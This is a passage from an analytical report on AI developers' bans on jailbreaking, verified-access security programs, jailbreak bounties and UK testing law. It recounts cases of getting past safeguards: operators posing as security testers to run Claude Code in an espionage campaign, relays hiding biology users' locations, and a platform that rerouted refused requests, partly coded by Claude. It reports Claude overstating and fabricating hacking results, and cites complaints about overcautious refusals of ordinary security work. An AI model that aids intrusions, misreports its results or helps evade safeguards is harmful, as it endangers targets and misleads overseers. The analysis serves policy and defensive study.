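Bans also push good-faith researchers towards open models. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most independent testing concentrated on Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Llama was attractive partly because researchers could download it and attack it on a local machine without risking the loss of an account.

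Some of those researchers would have chosen Llama anyway. Serious testing often requires access to a model's inner workings, a copy from before its safety training, and an assurance that the developer won't change the model mid-study. Closed services rarely offer any of these. OpenAI's models still attracted plenty of testing despite the prohibition, because they were powerful and widely used. The 2024 paper supports the claim that bans shifted some research towards open models, but it gives no estimate of how much.

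The shift has benefits. A researcher running a local copy knows that a refusal came from the model itself. Longpre and colleagues point out that on a closed service it is hard to tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request, or the website cut the answer short. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists widespread red teaming among the advantages of open models. Some jailbreaks that researchers develop on open models also work on closed ones, so companies that forbid testing can still learn from tests of Llama.

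Open models also carry some legal risk. Llama 2's licence let Meta withdraw permission to use the model from anyone who used its output in certain intellectual property lawsuits. But Meta could not delete the researcher's copy, so losing the licence is a much weaker threat than losing an account.

The downside is that flaws in closed systems get less scrutiny, which probably affects closed models with fewer users most. A researcher who tested Inflection's Pi ran a similar risk of a ban to one who tested ChatGPT, but for a much smaller audience.

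Researchers and abusers move to open models in different proportions and for different reasons. Phishers can leave a closed model and lose little, but abusers who want the newest capabilities stay and pay for accounts. The researchers who might have found the flaws those abusers exploit are among the people with the most reason to leave. The WormGPT variant sold in February 2025 relied on a way around Grok's safeguards, and an outside researcher now needs xAI's permission to look for such a weakness.

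## The 2025 Claude espionage campaign and what bans tell developers

Defenders of bans also argue that catching abusers gives a developer signals of abuse, which help even if the abusers come back. The most detailed public example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic found among Claude's users in 2025.

### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs as well as write them, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators posed as security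 testers.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from looking for weaknesses to using them. Anthropic inferred the split from the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations a second. In one of its two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Even with the operator's longest time and Claude's shortest, the human share of the total was about 14% in both.

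During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate", and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on systems to detect such attacks earlier. It did not report how many accounts it had closed or whether the group came back.

### Outside criticism

Some security specialists doubted the report. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that other users could not. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces (such as internet addresses) that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them.

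Anthropic's own findings partly support the skeptics. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up, for example claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The 80 to 90% figure therefore includes work that achieved nothing. The operators also relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic sees this as a reason to expect similar attacks from less skilled groups, but the reliance on standard tools also makes the campaign less novel than the report's title suggests.

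The complaint about missing indicators is the more serious one for the argument about signals. Anthropic says it shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organizations. A bank that wasn't among them got a description of the attack but nothing it could search for in its own records. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 threat report lists web domains and internet addresses for some cases.

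### Which part of the ban produced the information

According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Monitoring would presumably have caught the campaign without a clause forbidding jailbreak attempts, and Anthropic's rules against hacking were enough to justify closing the accounts. The clause did not deter the group, so this case is evidence for monitoring and account bans but not for the clause.

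Closing the accounts stopped the group from using them but gave Anthropic no information beyond what was already in the account logs. Anthropic could have used those logs to warn the targets and retrain its classifiers without closing the accounts, although few people would want it to leave them open.

Some leads come from outside the developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, that produced articles for African news sites praising Russia. OpenAI began investigating the account after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a supposed expert institute in Israel whose website carried copied academic work. Much of that evidence was on the open web, where OpenAI's terms do not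 apply.

Developers can still learn from an account's records after banning it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Anthropic says the patterns challenge the traditional assumption that a hacker's technical sophistication, or range of techniques, shows how much risk they pose. The sample is limited because it includes only people Anthropic caught.

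### The biology cases

Breaking into other people's networks without permission is clearly abuse. Anthropic had much weaker evidence of abuse in five cases it disclosed in September 2026, in which it cut off life-science users who had hidden their location or the purpose of their work. Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because naming them could put them in danger.

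| Research | What the user hid | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on the chikungunya virus | Location, and content, through a service that keeps no records | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu in mammals | Location, behind a US server and an anonymous email address | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | Location, behind a reseller's account | Did not block it |
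| Venom molecules, for drug design | Location | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesign of toxins | Location, and the identity of the toxins in progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

All five projects were dual-use, meaning the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. The safeguards worked in the first two cases, which were closest to what Anthropic had designed them to stop. In the third, Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, but the research concerned a change that weakens the virus. Anthropic's filters let most of the toxin work through because they were meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules.

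The chikungunya case is the most useful for the argument about bans because Anthropic reported what happened afterwards. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to several companies' models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

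Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays that hid the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. By then, the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through partners that keep no records of requests.

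Anthropic says the activity after the ban "gave more clarity on the earlier findings". The platform's developer had written a test that failed whenever the kind of request Claude normally refuses went to Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described the problem as excessive refusals. Anthropic also saw documents showing that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

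A defender of bans can fairly count this as a gain in information, but Anthropic got it only because the ban failed to keep the operator out. If the ban had worked, the virologists could have kept using the competitor's model, and Anthropic would have seen none of their work. Anthropic already couldn't see the activity of customers who had moved to services without records. It now lists data retention among the requirements for offering its biology capabilities safely.

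CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* slightly misreports what the five cases show. It takes a caveat about evidence of capability that Anthropic wrote about laboratory tests of its models and applies it to the cases. Anthropic presented the cases as real-world evidence that such tests cannot provide. It concluded that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, but did not conclude that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

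### Concealment as evidence

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* attributes the closures to sensitive research combined with attempts to conceal it. Rules let a developer act without proving what the user wanted. They also make hiding suspicious, because someone who is breaking no rule has less reason to hide. This is the best case for prohibitions in the argument about signals, since monitoring alone could not have shown whether the toxin researcher meant to make a painkiller or a poison.

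However, in the last two of the five cases, Anthropic's stated reason was its policy on supported regions, which covers the countries where it offers Claude. The jailbreak clause would not have fit these cases well. The venom researcher, for example, seems to have had little need to get past the safeguards because they blocked little of the work.

Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of bad intent. In a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, a student who wants homework help has to hide their location just as a weapons designer does. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious, but it can also have an innocent explanation. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in quarterly progress reports, but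 those reports presumably went to whoever ran or funded the program, so the vagueness may have been meant for them and not for Anthropic.

A jailbreak prohibition has the same weakness. Good-faith researchers who fear losing their accounts have a reason to test under other names, as abusers do. If a developer allowed testing by anyone who gave a name and a plan, honest testers would have little reason to hide, and concealment would be much better evidence of bad intent. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology, saying that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

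Reporting flaws openly does not prove good faith either. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into. A developer that looked only at the reward program would have taken this person for a helpful researcher.

### Closing an account or watching it

A developer that finds an abuser can close the account at once or leave it open for a while to learn more. OpenAI's February 2026 report includes an example of what a developer can learn from an open account. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without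 ChatGPT's help.

The user's other reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics for silencing critics, and Chinese open models running on the operation's own machines. OpenAI checked some of these claims against public posts and found a hashtag from the Takaichi report on several sites, though hardly anyone had viewed the posts. OpenAI eventually closed the user's account.

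This user moved to other tools after a refusal and before any ban, and OpenAI does not describe what the user did after losing the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) does report a return, which it calls "recidivism", by an influence operation that was probably Russian. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other companies' models. If so, closing its ChatGPT accounts could interrupt only part of the work.

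If OpenAI had closed the Chinese user's account after the refusal in mid-October, it would have missed the status report. Leaving the account open did little harm, because ChatGPT was only editing text for people who were already running their campaign. OpenAI does not say whether it was watching the user on purpose. Abusers often reveal more in office work like this than in the requests that filters block. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which revealed that they kept backup social media accounts and tried to anticipate how platforms would enforce their rules.

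Waiting does much more harm when the abuser is breaking into networks. Suppose an operator runs 40 accounts, and the developer knows of five on the first day and finds five more each day. If the developer closes the first five at once, the operator pays $50 to replace them, at the earlier price of $10 each, and learns that it has been noticed. If the developer waits seven days, it can close all 40, which costs the operator $400. But if the operator starts on three new targets a day and breaks into one in six, it would attack 21 more organizations during those seven days and get into three or four. The figures are illustrative, but no plausible price for accounts would make the delay worthwhile. The delay could be justified only if the extra week revealed who the operators were or allowed the developer to warn targets in time.

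Anthropic closed each GTG-1002 account as it found it and kept investigating. This limited the damage but risked alerting the operators, who may have abandoned accounts that Anthropic had not yet found.

A developer can also discover misuse too late for a ban to stop it. One consultant used a single Claude subscription to build a phone surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. When Anthropic closed the account, the platform was already running on local machines with a different model. Anthropic learned how the platform worked, but the closure did not stop the surveillance.

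Better filters make it less risky to monitor a suspicious user instead of banning them. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which gave Anthropic a detailed picture of the research program. Because the filters kept the dangerous work away from stronger models, Anthropic judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help. Filters could not have limited Claude's help with the Mali platform in the same way, because most of what the consultant wanted was ordinary software engineering.

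### What deterrence does to the flags

The earlier example, in which a ban made flags more informative, included only researchers and abusers. Most people who try a jailbreak are probably neither, just curious. The next example, also with invented numbers, adds these curious people.

Suppose 1,000 accounts trigger flags in a month. Of these, 20 belong to abusers, 80 to researchers and 900 to curious users. The developer then adopts a ban that deters 10% of the abusers and 70% of the other two groups. That leaves 18 abusers, 24 researchers and 270 curious users, or 312 accounts. The abusers' share of flagged accounts rises from 2% to 5.8%.

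In general, if *s* is the share of abusers deterred and *h* the share of harmless users deterred, the ban multiplies the odds that a flagged account belongs to an abuser by

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *h*).

Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, so the odds triple from 20:980 to 18:294. If the ban deterred both groups equally, the ratio would be 1 and the flags would be no more informative than before.

The improvement is valuable if reviewers are scarce. A team that can examine only 200 accounts a month, picked at random, would find four abusers without the ban and between 11 and 12 with it. A team that can examine every account would find 20 without the ban and 18 with it, so the ban would only reduce its workload and the number of abusers by two.

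The ban also means losing the work of the 56 researchers who gave up. It saves 688 reviews, worth $34,400 if each takes half an hour and costs $50. But 630 of those reviews come from deterring the curious and only 56, worth $2,800, from deterring researchers. One well-documented flaw could easily be worth more than that to a company with millions of users. On these figures, the signal argument is a fairly good reason to discourage the curious but a poor one to discourage researchers.

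The next table separates the two effects. In the "exempt" row, the ban does not apply to researchers, but the developer cannot tell their accounts from other users' accounts. In the "registered" rows, researchers identify themselves in advance and the developer sets their flags aside.

| Policy | Abusers | Researchers | Curious | Abusers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20 | 80 | 900 | 2.0% |
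| No ban, researchers registered | 20 | 0 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Ban for everyone | 18 | 24 | 270 | 5.8% |
| Ban, researchers exempt | 18 | 80 | 270 | 4.9% |
| Ban, researchers registered | 18 | 0 | 270 | 6.3% |

Registering researchers without a ban hardly improves flags, because curious users still overwhelm the reviewers. This counts against the critics' suggestion that registration could replace the ban for this purpose. Combining the two gives the highest share of abusers among flagged users and lets all 80 researchers continue their work.

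Evasion would reduce the gain. Some abusers might respond to the ban by continuing as before but taking more care to avoid flags. If half of the remaining 18 did so, only nine of the 303 flagged accounts (3%) would belong to abusers, and the other nine abusers would be harder to find than without a ban. The biology users who hid behind resellers suggest this worry is realistic.

Other abusers might register as researchers. If two of the 18 did so, abusers would make up only 5.6% of the remaining flagged accounts, slightly less than under a ban on everyone, and the developer would be ignoring flags on two abusers it had approved. The operators of GTG-1002 had already claimed to be security testers, so a developer that registers researchers has to check what applicants tell it.

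## Verified access for security work in 2026

Many of the researchers whom safeguards block want help finding flaws in other software, not in the safeguards. A filter can't tell whether someone who asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) has permission to attack the system. In early April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun refusing exploit work it had accepted days before. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a much milder request, for help spotting patterns in the new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run when programmers save or share code.

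OpenAI and Anthropic responded to this problem with verified access. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April, alongside Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies kept their prohibitions and promised fewer refusals to people who could prove they did security work.

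### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's program is now called Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on systems and controlled research into flaws. Only organizations can apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may get access as an exception.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, turn on stricter account security and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. Organizations describe their security work and the account they will use. OpenAI doesn't offer the program in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

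Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but individuals with Blue still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Red loosens the safeguards on all three models and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model. The Vietnamese news site CafeF reports in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) that, in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced requests such as building exploits or getting past a login, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. An abuser who got into Red would therefore gain far more than one who opened another ordinary account.

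Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell access or build it into products for customers, and they must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. Some blocks remain after approval, even in Red.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had a single level of access until October, when the company divided it into three:

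| Tier | Who may apply | Main proof | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check, and a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | The same, plus evidence of an established testing team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
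| Specialized Access | Organizations | Detailed review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | None |

OpenAI restricts individuals mainly by model, and Anthropic restricts them by type of work. Someone with Defense Access can use Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos, but cannot use them to write attack tools.

An individual applying to Anthropic goes through the same kind of identity check as some ordinary Claude users. The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one item, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

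All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do to look for misuse. Members who start misusing their access therefore leave evidence, unlike the biology users who reached Claude through services that kept no records.

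### Tests of the model's own safeguards

Neither program gives permission for a jailbreak attempt. Anthropic says that approval changes only its safeguards against hacking and that its Usage Policy, which includes the clause on jailbreaking, "still applies in full". OpenAI's program covers systems that the user owns or has permission to test, so it does not itself permit attempts to jailbreak ChatGPT, which OpenAI owns.

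"Red teaming" in these programs means attacking computer systems with the model's help. A tester with Red Team Access can ask Claude to write an exploit for her employer's server, but she isn't allowed to try to trick Claude into explaining how to make a nerve agent. A company that wants to attack a chatbot it has built on Claude is in an awkward position, because the company owns the chatbot but some of the safeguards are Anthropic's.

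Approval removes one reason for jailbreak attempts. A malware analyst who gets a direct answer has no need to disguise the question, and her work should raise fewer flags. Someone testing the safeguards gains much less, because with the looser setting on, she would be testing a version of the model that the public never uses.

Approval could even make a researcher more cautious. In the earlier example, she needed a benefit above $1,100 to attempt a jailbreak. If her verified status is worth another $3,000 and the chance of a ban is still 0.2, she now needs more than $1,700. The developer also knows her legal name. An abuser with a throwaway account still faces a $104 threshold. A program meant to help honest security workers can therefore widen the gap in deterrence between abusers and the smaller group of workers who test the models themselves.

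### When proof separates the two groups

Economists call this kind of sorting "screening". People apply if looser safeguards are worth more to them than the burden of providing the required proof. A requirement therefore separates researchers from abusers only if access is worth that burden to researchers but not to abusers. If the burden is the same for both groups, the requirement favours whichever group values access more, which may be the abusers.

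The next table uses invented values for access. An honest applicant for the individual tier spends $50 on a security key. An abuser also spends $50 on a key, plus $20 for a stranger to pass the identity check. The $20 is the higher of the prices that shops were charging for checks on Claude accounts. The cost of a testing firm's evidence is a guess.

| Applicant | Value of access | Cost of identity check | Cost of a firm's evidence | Who applies |
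|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester at an established firm | $5,000 | $50 | $500 | Both tiers |
| Independent researcher | $2,000 | $50 | $30,000 | Individual tier only |
| Small-time fraudster | $500 | $70 | $20,000 | Individual tier only |
| Well-funded abuser | $50,000 | $70 | $20,000 | Both tiers |

The identity check stops nobody in this example. Requiring the evidence that the firm provides stops the fraudster, but it also excludes the independent researcher, who would have to found a company and hire certified testers, and it admits the abuser with the most money. Asking for more documents would make this worse, since the researcher is already excluded and the abuser has $30,000 to spare.

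Better checking raises costs only for people who forge applications. If reviewers reject three of every four forgeries, the well-funded abuser needs four attempts on average, which cost $80,000, and gives up. The tester with genuine papers still pays $500. In the individual tier, four attempts cost the fraudster $280, which is still worth paying.

Ideally, applicants would prove their legitimacy with something honest people already have. A published record of finding flaws takes years to build, so it is easy for a working researcher to show but hard for an impostor to fake. One early applicant's experience suggests that Anthropic gave such records weight. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes a practitioner who was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. The writer infers that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization,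 but this is only one case.

Anthropic follows this logic only partly. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a single recent CVE credit, but individuals can't apply for that tier however many credits they have. A record also doesn't prove good intentions. The extortionist who claimed to have earned rewards from two victims would have had one if the claim was true.

### Honest people who can't qualify

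Independent researchers who write exploits are the most obviously excluded, because both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organizations. University groups can apply to Anthropic as organizations, but it describes four kinds of Red Team applicant (in-house teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams), and an academic laboratory doesn't fit any of them well.

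Nationality and employer also affect who gets access. In October, Anthropic said that it considers the legal environment an organization works in, including the risk that somebody could compel the organization to share its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, since a government can force an honest company to hand over its access. But an honest researcher whose country raises them can do nothing about it, even by writing a better application.

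Others may not want to qualify. Many security researchers work under pseudonyms, and some have reason to avoid giving a company a passport and a selfie. A researcher may also object to the company keeping records of unpublished flaws in a client's software. Anthropic waives this record-keeping only for some organizations that already have an exemption for its most capable models.

These exclusions do little harm to people who can do their work with ordinary safeguards. Anthropic says its general models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without special approval. The exclusions hinder people whose work looks like an attack, such as those who must show that a flaw is exploitable before a manufacturer will fix it.

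### Abusers who pass as researchers

In its February report on distillation, Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations as the "pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". This is the best evidence that fraudsters find researcher status worth imitating. But Anthropic published the report about two months before it opened the Cyber Verification Program, and the fraudsters it described wanted accounts, usually to copy Claude. It gave no figures for each pathway and didn't say that anybody had used a research program to get looser safeguards against hacking.

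OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form says the extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the affected individuals, apologized and asked them to apply again. It didn't say whether the fault had let any abusers through, and the people who lost access presumably included some who had done nothing wrong.

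An abuser can also steal an approved account instead of applying for one, and both companies seem to have planned for this. OpenAI's security key makes a stolen password useless on its own. Anthropic has required members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access on December 15. Storm-2139 used stolen Azure keys for over seven weeks, so a seven-day limit would have forced the group to keep stealing new ones.

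A tier's strictness should depend on what it unlocks. Suppose a developer approves 990 researchers and ten abusers, and each researcher gains $1,000 from access. The program is worth having if each abuser does less than $99,000 of additional harm. That seems likely if the looser model mostly explains malware, and much less likely if it writes working attacks on banks. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a company might accept a weak check for its lowest tier and still require the US government's involvement for its highest.

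### A banned account and a Samsung television

In October 2026 a security researcher who uses the name log4j said that OpenAI had closed their account for reverse engineering, or taking apart finished software to learn how it works. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from log4j.

According to log4j, a 2025 Samsung television kept showing oddly well-targeted advertisements. Its software was encrypted, so log4j opened the set, connected to its circuit board and gained full control. The researcher then published posts claiming that the television monitored sound and the picture on screen. About two days later, on October 23, OpenAI disabled the researcher's account. CafeF reports that nobody had independently confirmed the claims and that Samsung had not commented publicly.

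OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason for the ban and included an appeals button, but didn't describe the offending activity. log4j denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit flaws, and blames a primitive classifier. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* states as fact that log4j used those tools to hack the television. But log4j's post about the ban didn't mention the television, and OpenAI had not confirmed what it flagged, so the two may be unrelated.

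Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that users should not lose accounts just for reverse-engineering devices. He said the blocks were largely accidental and resulted from difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He also said that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, does not prohibit reverse engineering. He was describing such blocks in general, not reporting a finding about log4j's account.

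If log4j's version is right, there was no jailbreak attempt, and OpenAI closed the account because the classifier misjudged ordinary work. In that case, repealing the jailbreak clause would not have prevented the closure, although a better appeals process might have. Other users gave conflicting accounts of appeals, also unverified. One said that OpenAI refused an appeal within an hour with a form letter, while another said that repeated appeals got an account reopened in about 20 minutes.

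log4j put the loss at about $500, plus some saved-up resets of usage limits. That is a tenth of the $5,000 assumed for a researcher's account in the earlier example, but still 25 times the $20 assumed for an abuser's.

Permission seems to count for a lot in such cases. In April, Phan (2026) described how Codex started with limited access to a Samsung television's browser and gained full control of the set. This was plainly an attack, and a more aggressive use of Codex than the one log4j admits to, but Phan thanked OpenAI for partnering on the project. The day after log4j's ban, another user asked OpenAI whether people may analyse and take control of their own devices with standard access or need Daybreak. The question is fair, because researchers can't apply for an exemption without knowing that their work needs one. It is also unclear whether log4j had applied.

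Matt Brown, principal consultant at Brown Fine Security, said he had run into similar restrictions. He used GLM 5.3, an open model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the internet-connected gauge on his propane tank, and said that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and alternative models. His case is clearer evidence of displacement than most evidence about criminals, because he named the model and gave his reason. The open model was good enough for him because he wanted to examine a gauge, not test Codex's safeguards.

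### Invited jailbreak bounties

Developers authorize some people to attack their safeguards and pay them if they succeed. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks, for which it refers researchers to private campaigns. The public program accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans, so OpenAI will consider paying a researcher who shows how an abuser could return after a ban.

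The main private campaign concerns biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and considered applications from others. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

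Anthropic has run similar programs through HackerOne. An early invitation-only program paid up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave testers access to unreleased safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect its more capable models. Anthropic says the program is partly meant to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic also takes reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, and has proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

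These bounty programs solve the screening problem better than verified access does. A tester doesn't need a weapon recipe to do useful work, because the developer chooses the questions and judges the answers. An abuser who joins gains a real advantage, permission to search for jailbreaks, but has to give a name and reveal any method that earns a reward. Success is also hard to fake, because a prompt succeeds only if it gets all five answers.

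The scope is much narrower than the research that the bans deter. OpenAI's private program covers one kind of jailbreak in one field. A researcher who studies whether safeguards are weaker in Swahili, or how often a model helps with romance scams, has nothing to submit. OpenAI might consider a flaw outside the listed categories of its public program if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix, but measuring how often a model fails rarely identifies a flaw with a clear fix.

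The reward is also less generous than it looks. If 50 equally good testers compete for one $50,000 reward and one wins, each can expect $1,000 on average, or $25 an hour for 40 hours of work. The other 49 get nothing unless OpenAI grants a partial award.

Many academics would work for less if they could publish. But OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty made all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential, and participants in the current program also sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but the rule covers much more than the prompt. A tester who found that the safeguards were weak in general, or that OpenAI had been slow to repair them, could not say so without OpenAI's permission. The 90-day limit that Longpre and colleagues proposed would give OpenAI time for repairs and still let the public learn how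 well the safeguards had held.

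## Three government rules: UK abuse-image testing, US copyright law and the Fable 5 order

A company can waive its own rule against jailbreaking, but not a criminal statute or an export order. Between 2024 and 2026, three government rules faced the objection that they mostly burden people who mean no harm, which critics also raise against the companies' bans.

### Britain's defence for authorized testers

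In the UK it is a crime to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including images made with AI. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that the law exposed developers to prosecution even if they made such images only to test a model's safety.

Someone who tested an image generator's safeguards committed the offence as soon as the test found a flaw, because the evidence was an illegal image. Careful developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked, and others could get abuse images removed only after offenders had made and shared them.

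Offenders kept making abuse images with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, removed 426 items between January and October 2025, twice as many as a year earlier, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The count apparently covers only AI-made material. Images of children aged two or under rose from five in 2024 to 92 in 2025. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. It found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025 alone, which the government calls a rise of 26,385%, implying that the IWF found 13 in 2024.

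These figures are good evidence that the law had not stopped offenders, though they also depend on how hard the IWF looked. They are weaker evidence that testing would help, because many offenders train an ordinary model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The IWF found one web page with links to models trained on the likenesses of 128 named victims. A developer that tests its model before release can give offenders a worse starting point, but it can't supervise what they do with a downloaded copy.

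On November 12, 2025, UK ministers proposed amending a crime bill already before Parliament to let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child safety charities check AI models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the change would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source". The bill already included a narrower power to authorize tests of image generators built for abuse. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. He told peers two weeks later that the amendments were "vital in safeguarding the public", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing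 Bill Debate* (2025).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) requires a test to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or whether people could use it for that. The tester needs an authorization from the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. Ministers may attach conditions, suspend or withdraw the authorization, charge fees to recover the government's costs, and make breaking a condition an offence punishable with a fine. The defence can cover many crimes, including possession of indecent photographs of children, sharing intimate images and possession of written guides to abuse.

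The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and its testing section has been in force since June 29. But the section only lets ministers create the defence through regulations. Testers have no more protection than before until ministers make those regulations and approve them individually. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives June 29 as the start date for the whole act, but the act's commencement section lets ministers choose when much of it starts. The new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for abuse, which carries up to five years in prison, had not taken effect by late August.

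That new offence has its own defence for people who acted to prevent or investigate crime. A tester who relied on it would have to prove it in court after being charged, and few careful people would take that risk. An authorization establishes beforehand that the test is legal. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to judge researchers by what they had done, but that gives testers little reassurance when they could go to prison for guessing wrong.

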